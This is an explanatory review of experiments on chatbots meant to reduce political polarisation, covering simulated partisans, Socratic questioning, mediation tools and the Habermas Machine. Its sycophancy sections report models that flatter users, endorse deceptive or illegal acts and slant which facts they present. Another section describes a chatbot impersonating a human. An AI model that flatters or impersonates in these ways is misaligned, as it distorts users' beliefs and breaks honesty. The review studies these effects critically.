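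The third experiment added two control groups. Democrats either talked to a Republican chatbot, debated a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or played the arcade game Space Invaders, each for ten minutes. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, which is still cold, compared with 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game (d = 0.58 and 0.59). Evidently, neither chatting with an AI system about something else nor a ten-minute distraction has this effect.

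The difference between the groups could have other explanations. Only the treatment group played the part of a non-partisan policy researcher, which might have encouraged people to answer like one. The study also had no group that read a page describing what Republicans think about the environment. Reading might have worked as well as talking to the chatbot, since text did about as well as conversation in the persuasion experiments.

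In the fourth experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes either to an opposing chatbot about immigration or to the pet chatbot. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they picked. After the political conversation, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% in the control group. The difference of about six percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.025), and politeness is a less likely explanation for it than for a change in thermometer ratings, because the choice had consequences. However, writing about death is an unappealing alternative, and people offered something pleasant instead might have chosen differently.

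In the fifth experiment, 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute conversation, and the researchers contacted them again a week later. Immediately after the conversation, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group (d = 0.46). After a week, the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. The researchers consider this decline consistent with how the effects of other brief depolarising treatments fade.

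A small part of the effect may have lasted. Many of the later ratings were near zero, which makes the average a poor summary. A comparison of ranks found a small but significant difference, about a fifth of the original effect. Pooling these data with a follow-up to the third experiment gave d = 0.12, with most of the effect among the stronger partisans. The researchers had not planned the pooled analysis, so it is better treated as a reason to run another study. They hope that repeated conversations would build lasting warmth, since a bot is always available. But evidence on repeating other treatments is mixed, and nobody in these experiments talked to the chatbot twice.

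### Information or charm

Lira Luttges and colleagues think synthetic contact works mainly by supplying information. They had a language model rate 4,012 conversations, and the political chatbots scored much higher than the pet chatbot for contradicting stereotypes of a group (2.83 against 1.33 on a five-point scale). The differences in empathy and friendliness were smaller. But under the scoring rules, any chatbot that represents no social group gets the lowest score for contradicting stereotypes, so the pet chatbot was almost certain to score low.

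For the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers rewrote the political chatbot's prompt, partly to stop it from claiming to be human. The new prompt told it to be warm and humorous, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where its own party was wrong, and emphasise shared values when they came up naturally. The pet chatbot was still told to treat the conversation as an exercise in disagreement, so the two chatbots in these experiments also differed in manner. The third experiment used the plainer prompt, and the scoring model rated its Republican chatbot as slightly less empathetic than the pet chatbot, so it is better evidence that charm is unnecessary.

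When Santoro and Broockman had human opponents discuss what they liked or disliked about the parties, warmth did not significantly increase. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that political conversation with a bot did increase it, and they suggest that people listen better when nobody is there to judge them. They may be right, but they also told their participants to learn how the other side thinks, whereas the human pairs explained their own views to each other. An experiment that gave people the same task with a human and with a bot could separate these explanations.

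### Separating party from agreement

A conversation with a political opponent usually combines the other party's label with disagreement. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used chatbots to separate the two. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their view. Each participant then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was randomly assigned to speak as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with what the participant had written.

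Kim and colleagues expected surprising conversations to have the largest effects. A Republican who agrees with a Democrat might give the Democrat a reason to reconsider their view of Republicans, while one who disagrees gives them none. The table shows the effects relative to talking with a member of one's own party who agreed.

| Outcome | Opponent who agreed | Co-partisan who disagreed | Opponent who disagreed |
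|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −5.3* | −3.1* | −3.0* |
| Warmth toward the out-party | +4.3* | +0.9 | +2.3* |
| Warmth toward one's own party | −1.0* | −2.3* | −0.7 |
| Perceived distance between the parties on the issue | −9.6* | −4.6* | −0.9 |
| Satisfaction with the conversation (1–5) | −0.3* | −0.8* | −0.7* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The first four outcomes use 0–100 scales.*

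A chatbot that spoke as a member of the other party and agreed with the participant reduced affective polarisation by 5.29 points, mostly by making people warmer toward the other party. One that spoke as a member of the participant's own party and disagreed reduced it by 3.12 points, but mainly by making people colder toward their own party. This second effect was significant only among Democrats. Participants' positions on the issue did not become detectably more or less extreme in any group.

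Everyone in this experiment had a conversation, so the figures do not show how any of these chatbots compares with having no conversation. Kim and colleagues defend the agreeing co-partisan as a baseline because most political talk takes place among people who agree. But if such a conversation makes people a little more partisan, this baseline would make all three reductions look larger than they are.

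Talking to an opponent who disagreed reduced affective polarisation by 3.02 points, which fits the hypothesis poorly because that conversation was supposed to be unsurprising. Among participants who correctly recognised the chatbot's stance, the effect was smaller (1.81 points) and not statistically significant. Many did not recognise it. When the chatbot was supposed to disagree, 37% of those who talked to an opponent and 46% of those who talked to a co-partisan did not report that it mostly had.

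The prompts may be partly responsible. Kim and colleagues told the disagreeing chatbots that people underestimate how much they agree with their opponents, and instructed the chatbots to correct this misperception. The agreeing chatbots received no such instruction, so the groups differed in more than party and agreement. Even so, affective polarisation was on average 2.7 points lower after the two surprising conversations than after the two predictable ones, though the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

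At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants completed what looked like an unrelated survey, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. One difference remained, which was that people who had talked to a co-partisan who disagreed with them still placed their own party about 4 points further from their own view than the comparison group did.

Participants were less satisfied with all three of these conversations than with the agreeing co-partisan, and trusted AI less afterwards. They also said they were less willing to discuss politics again with the group the chatbot represented. Among those who had talked to an opponent, this lower willingness may only reflect a preference for talking to their own side, because the comparison group was answering about co-partisans.

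### Accuracy as a test

Both research teams influence how users see millions of people by choosing who will speak for those people. Lira Luttges and colleagues ask the model to play a typical opponent, so its training shapes what the opponent is like and the prompt shapes how the opponent speaks. The result can be a caricature or a flattering portrayal, but it is at least meant to resemble real opponents.

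In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's opinion did not depend on what real partisans think. When a Democrat was assigned an agreeing opponent, the chatbot had to open with "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you", whatever the Democrat had written. If only 10% of Republicans shared the Democrat's view on abortion, this opening would still be literally true, because 10% of Republicans is several million people. But leaving out the other 90% is framing by selection, and the Democrat may well conclude that the parties are closer on abortion than they are.

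Americans tend to exaggerate the distance between the parties, so the fall of 9.64 points in perceived distance may have been a correction for many participants. The experiment cannot show whether it was, because each person estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with a statement based on that person's own words, and nobody had surveyed real Democrats and Republicans about all those statements. Participants who met one of the surprising chatbots rated its accuracy as a representative of its party below the midpoint of the scale. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had violated people's expectations, but some participants may have been right that the chatbots were inaccurate. The one effect that clearly lasted was on how far people thought their own party was from them, and a randomly assigned opinion had produced that belief.

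A drop in animosity does not show that a chatbot portrayed the other party accurately, since a flattering portrayal would reduce animosity too. Designers need to measure accuracy separately. Lira Luttges and colleagues did so in their second experiment by asking real partisans, the chatbot and the users the same questions, then checking whether the users' estimates moved toward the partisans' answers. It would help to report how many users became less accurate, because an improvement in the average can hide them. The questions should also cover the subject of the conversation, which the experiment's six statements about consumer habits did only loosely.

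Another check is to show the chatbot's messages to the people it speaks for. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) did this in *GroupEnvoy*, a small study outside party politics. Their chatbot represented Chinese international students in conversations with Japanese students, and drew on a recorded discussion among Chinese students. Two reviewers from the represented group judged 30 of its replies. One accepted 29 and the other 28 as things the group had said or as consistent with its views. The failures included mixing up details of different students' lives and making claims with no basis in the discussion.

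This kind of review can miss a chatbot that is faithful to every statement in a discussion but emphasises the most agreeable ones. Some of the Japanese students found the chatbot too accommodating, and one said that if the AI ignored cultural differences to please them, "it defeats the purpose". Only 17 Japanese students took part. Those who talked to the chatbot did not change significantly more than those who read the same material as a document, and those who read the document found it easier to imagine the Chinese students as individuals. A political party is far larger and more varied than one group of students, so a chatbot speaking for a party would need reviewers from different parts of it.

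### Research tool or product

Assigning agreement at random suits the question Kim and colleagues were asking. Outside the laboratory, people's opinions match their party so often that researchers struggle to study either alone. Matching human participants by opinion is expensive and leaves many without a partner, and researchers cannot make several hundred people equally courteous. Kim and colleagues therefore describe AI as a methodological tool, not as a way to reduce polarisation. Later in the paper, however, they suggest that AI systems could reduce polarisation by introducing this kind of surprise.

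The case for such a product is weaker. Researchers can tell participants after an experiment that chance decided the chatbot's opinion, but someone who hears from an app that many of their opponents agree with them will reasonably take this as information about their opponents. A more honest chatbot might agree only where surveys show that a substantial share of the other party does, and state the share. Users could still be surprised by real agreement, though perhaps with a smaller effect. A company would also have a commercial reason to prefer a chatbot that claims to belong to the user's own party and agrees with them, because users liked that version best.

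Synthetic contact is less precise as a research tool. It lets an experimenter give hundreds of people a similar opponent, but that opponent is a model's portrayal of a partisan, which can change with the model and the prompt. Lira Luttges and colleagues used two models and two prompts. Synthetic contact has more in its favour as a product, because it is cheap, people who refuse to meet a human opponent may accept it, and designers can check and correct the portrayal. The researchers propose building such chatbots into news apps and social media. Their evidence supports a short-lived gain in warmth among paid online participants in the US, on two issues.

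A product may not need to impersonate anyone. The listening chatbot that Hruschka and Appel tested argued against users' views as an AI system, without claiming to speak for a party. It still left users somewhat warmer toward people who disagreed with them. This design avoids the difficulty of portraying opponents fairly, but it would not teach users what those opponents think.

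## Chatbots that question the user, and chatbots that agree

Almost all the chatbots described so far gave users something from the other side, whether an argument, a survey figure or a simulated opponent's opinion. A chatbot can instead leave out the opposing case and either ask users to explain their existing view or agree with it. In the main experiments, questioning made extreme positions milder, while agreement made positions slightly more extreme, mainly when the chatbot supplied supporting facts.

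### Asking people for their reasons

Deliberation.io is an open-source website where organisers assemble public consultations from ready-made parts (*DELIBERATION.IO*; Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025). In one of these parts, the "Socratic dialogue", a language model questions participants about their opinions. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two experiments on this dialogue, with 5,000 participants in total.

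The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. The Socratic chatbot asked open questions about the participant's argument and offered no answers or opinions. The registered plan, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley and colleagues, 2025), describes the comparison groups. Some participants wrote a paragraph supporting their view without any AI. Others talked to a chatbot that helped them manage their feelings about the issue, or to one that corrected only their grammar. These comparisons separate the effect of the questioning from the effects of other things that might moderate people's views, such as writing down their reasons, calming down or using an AI system at all.

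People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after any of these alternatives. Regression to the mean should be about as large in the comparison groups, so it does not explain the difference.

The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and used grammar correction as the only comparison for the Socratic chatbot. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, the issue on which Democrats and Republicans had initially agreed most. Positions hardly changed on issues that participants had not discussed, and the effects had partly faded a month later.

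A chatbot that adds no information can only bring out doubts and exceptions that the user already half recognises. These may be more common on issues where the parties' views overlap, which would explain why views on abortion moved most.

Grammar correction may not be a neutral comparison, because people whose arguments come back in better prose could become more attached to them. That would make the Socratic chatbot look more effective than it is. The first experiment is less open to this objection, because the Socratic chatbot also did better than unaided writing. But the registry lists that experiment as running from 6 to 28 February 2025 and being registered on 26 February. If these dates are right, most of the data collection came before registration, which gives readers less assurance than preregistration normally would.

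Braley and colleagues made the thoughtfulness of participants' arguments a main outcome, in line with the theory that people moderate because they reason better, but the transcripts did not support that theory. Enríquez attributes the moderation to people considering more perspectives rather than making better arguments. The people who moderated most started with little confidence in their opinion, tended to follow political leaders and had little contact with the other party. A person with firm convictions would presumably benefit less from the exercise.

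A question can also carry an argument. "What would you say to a parent whose child was shot?" and "What would you say to a woman whose violent ex-husband is out of prison?" both ask for reasons, but they steer the user toward opposite conclusions. On deliberation.io, whoever runs the consultation can set the chatbot's prompt. Washington, D.C. has already used the platform in city proceedings, in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Participants in Enríquez's experiments felt equally in control in every condition, but people steered by leading questions might say the same.

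### Arguing for one's own side, or against it

If considering other perspectives moderates people's views, arguing for the other side ought to moderate them even more. Teachers often assign students the side they disagree with for this reason, and some classroom studies have found that it reduces polarisation. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, randomly assigning 527 US Democrats and Republicans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Of these, 469 argued with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone.

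The chatbot always argued against whichever side the participant took. People who defended their own view therefore heard a case against it, while those who played devil's advocate heard a case for what they really believed.

| Participant's task | Who argued for the participant's real view | Who argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defend it to a chatbot | Participant | Chatbot |
| Attack it in front of a chatbot | Chatbot | Participant |
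| Defend it in an essay | Participant | Nobody |
| Attack it in an essay | Nobody | Participant |

Contrary to Zhu and colleagues' prediction, people who defended their own view to the chatbot showed the larger immediate fall in affective polarisation (d = 0.21), measured as the gap between their ratings of people who agreed and people who disagreed with them on the issue. Their opinions also moved further toward the other side (d = 0.20).

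Comparing the chatbot groups with the essay writers suggests why. Among people defending their own view, those who faced the chatbot changed their opinions more than the essay writers did (d = 0.43) and reported a better understanding of the other side's perspective (d = 0.74). Their affective polarisation also fell more, though this difference was of borderline significance (d = 0.33, p = 0.058). Among people attacking their own view, those who faced the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side than the essay writers did (d = 0.53). Hearing an eloquent defence of what they already believed seems to have undone some of the benefit of arguing against it. All of these comparisons are imprecise because there were so few essay writers. About one in six of the people told to argue against their own view to the chatbot did not do so, which probably made devil's advocacy look less effective.

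The chatbot's manner mattered only for participants who played devil's advocate. Their affective polarisation fell more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win the argument (d = 0.26). An adversarial chatbot did no detectable harm to people defending their own view, although Hruschka and Appel had found that a blunt chatbot left people colder toward opponents.

Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session on a different issue. Before it began, those who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a general measure of perspective-taking than they had at the end of the first session (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people forgot the chatbot's rebuttals sooner than the arguments they had come up with themselves, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. This is better treated as an idea for another study, because the analysis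 was exploratory, a third of the participants had dropped out, the comparison with essay writers relied on ten people, and those who argued against their own view made no significant gain over the whole study.

Those who had defended their own view did not show this delayed rise, and their affective polarisation had rebounded by the second session. The new ratings were of opponents on a new issue, so they don't show whether people still felt warmer toward opponents on the old one.

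Both research teams found that a chatbot did better, on at least some measures, than having people write alone in defence of their own view. Enríquez's chatbot asked questions and Zhu's argued back. Writing down one's reasons is therefore unlikely to be what moderates people.

### Agreement and extreme opinions

Language models tend to agree with users or flatter them, which is known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law.

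The main evidence on politics comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The model validated some participants’ opinions on gun control, and questioned others’ opinions and introduced other perspectives. With the rest, it either discussed gun control without special instructions or talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

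Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the harm came from the chatbot researchers had told to be sycophantic.

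The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. People who had talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up more extreme than people who had talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

An experiment on ranked-choice voting, an electoral system that many people know little about, gave a similar result. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports that slanted information strongly affected people's opinions of the system, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect.

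A one-sided selection of facts can mislead even when each fact is true. Suppose there are ten sound studies of a gun law, five favourable and five unfavourable. A chatbot tells a supporter of the law about four of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. If the supporter takes these as a fair sample, they will think the evidence runs four to one in favour when it is evenly split. An opponent using the same chatbot may get the reverse impression. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines how a chatbot that agrees with its users can distort their beliefs without saying anything false.

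Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. A later study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did not find this. Its participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks, and those with a sycophantic one rated themselves no higher relative to the average person than those with a neutral one (d = 0.06). The results may differ because Rathje's participants were discussing politics.

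*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots polarise people. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or put into shares. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot whose manner resembled ChatGPT's, for others they talked to a version instructed to make them more confident in their leaning, and for the rest they used no chatbot.

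The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot nevertheless narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments were supportive and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82% expected it to widen the gap.

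These results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, who also found no significant harm from a model given no instructions. In both studies, outcomes were worse with more sycophancy. But few of the 30 decisions resembled a partisan dispute. People may welcome a consideration they had missed about an investment but resist one about abortion.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from what the chatbot tells them while allowing for its usual flattery. As evidence, they note that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. But Rathje and colleagues also found that their participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased, and it is hard for people to allow for a bias they haven't noticed. People may discount flattery about their investments more readily than agreement with their politics, but neither study tested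 that.

### Why questions and praise might differ

The contrast may arise because being asked for reasons can expose gaps in a person's understanding, while praise gives them no cause to look for any. For example, someone who supports voter ID to prevent fraud may realise, when asked how common such fraud is, that they don't know.

This explanation is only partly supported. Enríquez showed that questioning moderates people more than unaided writing does, and the larger effect among people with low initial confidence is consistent with questions exposing gaps in their understanding. However, the outcomes that Braley and colleagues registered did not include how well people thought they understood the policy before and after the conversation, so nobody can tell whether the questions revealed ignorance. The transcripts suggest a somewhat different process, in which people thought of perspectives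 they had been ignoring.

The other half of the explanation, that praise entrenches people, is weaker than it sounds. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, praise without facts left people no more extreme than disagreement without facts. It seems that a sycophantic chatbot does harm mainly through the facts it selects.

Some evidence also suggests that asking questions is not enough. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview also relied on users' own reasons, and it was often the weakest of their treatments. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the number of questions the chatbot asked did not predict how far choices converged. This finding is only correlational, and many of the questions may have been routine requests for detail.

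The evidence is better explained by which considerations people end up thinking about. Enríquez's questions led users to perspectives other than their own, and Zhu's chatbot stated the opposing case outright. Even the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment devoted almost two fifths of its arguments to the other side, and choices converged more when that share was higher. The sycophantic chatbot that supplied facts worked in the opposite direction. A direct test would randomly assign people to a questioning or a praising chatbot on the same issue, give both groups the same facts or none, and ask people to rate their own understanding before and after.

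### What users choose

People tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeing ones and chose to talk to them. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Kim and colleagues' participants were least satisfied with the party-playing chatbots that disagreed with them.

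A company that measures success by satisfaction or repeat visits therefore has a reason to avoid conversations that make people's views more moderate. Cheng and colleagues call these incentives "perverse", because the feature that causes harm also keeps users engaged. OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable", as Scientific American reported in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Users also regard a chatbot that challenges them as biased, even if its purpose is to correct a one-sided picture.

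The preference for agreement may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This is compatible with the result from Ibrahim and colleagues, because they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one stripped of all validating language. People may want roughly as much agreement as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies on their 30 decisions. Every model favoured the user's leaning on average, but they found no upward trend among models released since 2024.

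So the market may not make chatbots more and more flattering, but it also gives companies little reason to make them less so. Letting users choose a style would not solve the problem, because most users who tried all three still chose the sycophantic one.

Users might accept a Socratic chatbot more readily than one that disagrees with them, because it asks about their opinion without contradicting it. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) found that participants in a data-labelling task responded well to a Socratic chatbot. But none of these experiments let people choose between a questioning chatbot and an agreeable one for a conversation about politics. For now, Socratic chatbots are most likely to be used where an organiser chooses one for everyone, such as in a public consultation or a classroom.

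## AI that mediates between people who disagree

Each chatbot described so far talked with one user at a time. Researchers have also placed language models between people who disagree, either to reword the messages they send each other or to draft a statement that a divided group can accept. The best-known experiments with these designs took place in 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now far out of date, so they are better evidence about the designs than about what current systems could achieve.

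### Rewording messages between opponents

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 people in the US for written online conversations about gun regulation. Each pair had one person who wanted stricter gun laws and one who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In about two thirds of the pairs, one of the two people had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The remaining pairs had no assistant and were the control group.

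The assistant offered three alternatives, in random order, when its user wrote a message of more than four words, and then on every other turn, whatever the tone of the message. One restated the partner's main point to show that the user had understood it. Another validated the partner's view by acknowledging, without agreeing, that someone could reasonably hold it. The third made the message more polite. If the user typed "Nobody needs a rifle like that", the restating version might begin "You're saying the rifle makes you feel safer at home" and then make the same objection. The user could send any of the three, edit one, or send the original, and the partner saw only the message that was sent.

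Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or two thirds. But in their text analysis they count only 899 messages replaced by a rewording, exactly half of 1,798. The larger totals may be double counts, because the numbers of people who received a first, second, third and fourth prompt add up to about 1,300, roughly half of 2,742. If so, participants still accepted two thirds of the suggestions, but received half as many suggestions as reported.

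The partners of assisted users benefited most. Among pairs who talked long enough for at least one prompt, partners rated the quality of the conversation, mainly how far they felt heard and respected, about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. Their respect for opponents (democratic reciprocity) was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in conversations that lasted through all four prompts. The assisted users did not rate the conversation more highly, but their respect for opponents rose by nearly as much as their partners' did.

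The 6-point figure needs some caution because only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to full length. Argyle and colleagues compared these conversations with control conversations of the same length. The comparison is fair only if the prompts did not affect who stayed. If the prompts drove away impatient people, the long assisted conversations would contain a larger share of patient people than the controls. The researchers ran several checks, which supported their assumption that the prompts had no such effect.

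Views on gun policy changed no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and find it reassuring, since it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without pushing anyone toward a position. The result is almost the reverse of the persuasion experiments, where opinions changed but feelings toward opponents mostly did not. The effects lasted no longer than in those experiments, though, and were gone after nearly three months. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from GPT-3's wording, because the control conversations had no interruptions. A plain reminder to reread each message before sending it might have achieved some of the same effect.

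### What the partner knew

Assisted users saw a short tutorial on the rewording tool, but Argyle and colleagues describe no similar notice for the users' partners. Although all participants had agreed to take part in a study, a partner who did not know about the assistant would have judged the user's attention by sentences that a language model had written. Restating someone's point is normally good evidence of listening because a person who hasn't listened can't do it, but the assistant let users do it with one click.

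Senders read and chose the wording, and they also came to respect their opponents more, so the courtesy was probably at least partly sincere. But their partners may also have misjudged the senders' opinions. The accepted rewordings contained more hedges, acknowledgement and expressions of agreement than the originals. To check that the content had survived, Argyle and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found the same mix before and after rewording. However, topic is a loose test of content. "We need background checks" and "I see why background checks bother you, though I lean toward them" share a topic, but the second makes the writer sound closer to the reader's position.

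This is framing by wording, and it could affect perceived polarisation, which the experiment did not measure. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the partners about the assistant and asking all of them where they think the sender stands. If the benefit disappeared among those who knew, it would have depended on a misunderstanding. A wider ethical question is whether the sender's consent is enough when the effect is mainly on someone else.

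### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind's mediator goes further, since the people it mediates between never exchange messages at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. They tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, which makes it one of the few large experiments in this field from outside the US. Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They knew that an algorithm wrote the group's statements. The procedure has six steps:

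1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, typically about 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
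5. Participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Everyone privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, the group votes again, and each person says whether they prefer the revised statement or the earlier one.

The models learned these tasks from data on almost 2,500 earlier participants. The writing model was trained on statements those people had rated highly, and the smaller model was trained on their rankings to predict preferences.

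A small invented case shows how the voting works. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about a 20 mph speed limit in their town. The model has written three statements: "20 mph everywhere", "20 mph near schools" and "keep the present limit". It predicts these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everywhere | Near schools | Keep |
| Ben | Keep | Near schools | Everywhere |
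| Chloe | Near schools | Everywhere | Keep |

If the system counted only first choices, the result would be a three-way tie. Instead, it uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer "near schools" to "everywhere", and Ana and Chloe prefer it to "keep". The system selects "near schools" because it wins both comparisons by two to one.

Sometimes preferences run in a circle, with the first statement beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, measuring the strength of each by its narrowest win. Adding a near copy of a statement does not split its vote under this method, which matters because a language model may write several versions of one idea.

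Ben might now object in his critique that slower traffic would delay the buses. A revised statement could exempt the bus routes, and the three would vote again.

The system's first election uses rankings predicted by the model, before anyone has voted. If the model misreads Ben's paragraph, it submits the wrong ranking for him. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and several of the machine's other developers accept that predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

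### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after an adjustment for length (the machine's averaged about 126 words and the humans' 105).

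This shows that the machine had a modest advantage over briefly trained amateurs. A professional mediator would normally talk to people, ask why they hold their positions and try again, whereas these mediators wrote one statement from the written opinions. Neither the machine nor the human mediators used critiques in this comparison. The machine was much faster, taking seconds while the humans took several minutes.

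The researchers also showed the statements to 155 outside raters, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements, with participants preferring the revised version to the original about two thirds of the time. People might favour a later version simply because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used only some of them. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that didn't.

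### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured agreement in each group by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's. A five-person group split three to two scores 20, and if one person joins the majority, the score rises to 60. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

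Tessler and colleagues tested whether reading other people's opinions would have this effect without a mediator. They had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions directly, and their level of agreement did not change. These groups wrote no critiques, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the group statement. But an exploratory analysis found that views converged to a similar degree in rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement, and those rounds had no critiques either. This suggests that people respond to a good statement of what they share, whether a person or an AI writes it.

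In this study, issue polarisation fell within small groups. The article reports no measure of how warmly participants felt toward people on the other side, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation removes the opportunity to build relationships. By contrast, the rewording assistant increased respect between opponents but did not shift their views on the issue. No study has compared the two designs directly or combined them.

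### Citizens' assemblies and later use

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot to represent the wider population discuss a public question and make recommendations. For an online version in April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. The machine's statements were about as popular as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again.

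Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could see whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also grew for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

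Such parallel shifts could mean that discussion leads people to similar conclusions, or that the model nudged every group in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further toward one side when the statements they received leaned further that way, and found no significant relationship. This makes a crude bias less likely, but the test could miss a slant that was equally strong in every group, or one that affected the choice of arguments without changing the overall position. The assembly had no unmediated groups for comparison. It also left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear, so the model could draw only on what participants already believed.

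*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) points out that only the design team had tested the machine and that the public could not use it. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that the developers did not intend to deploy it publicly. Related systems are in use, such as Stanford's online deliberation platform, where an automated moderator manages a video discussion while participants argue with each other directly. Stanford has used it with technology companies to gather citizens' views on AI agents.

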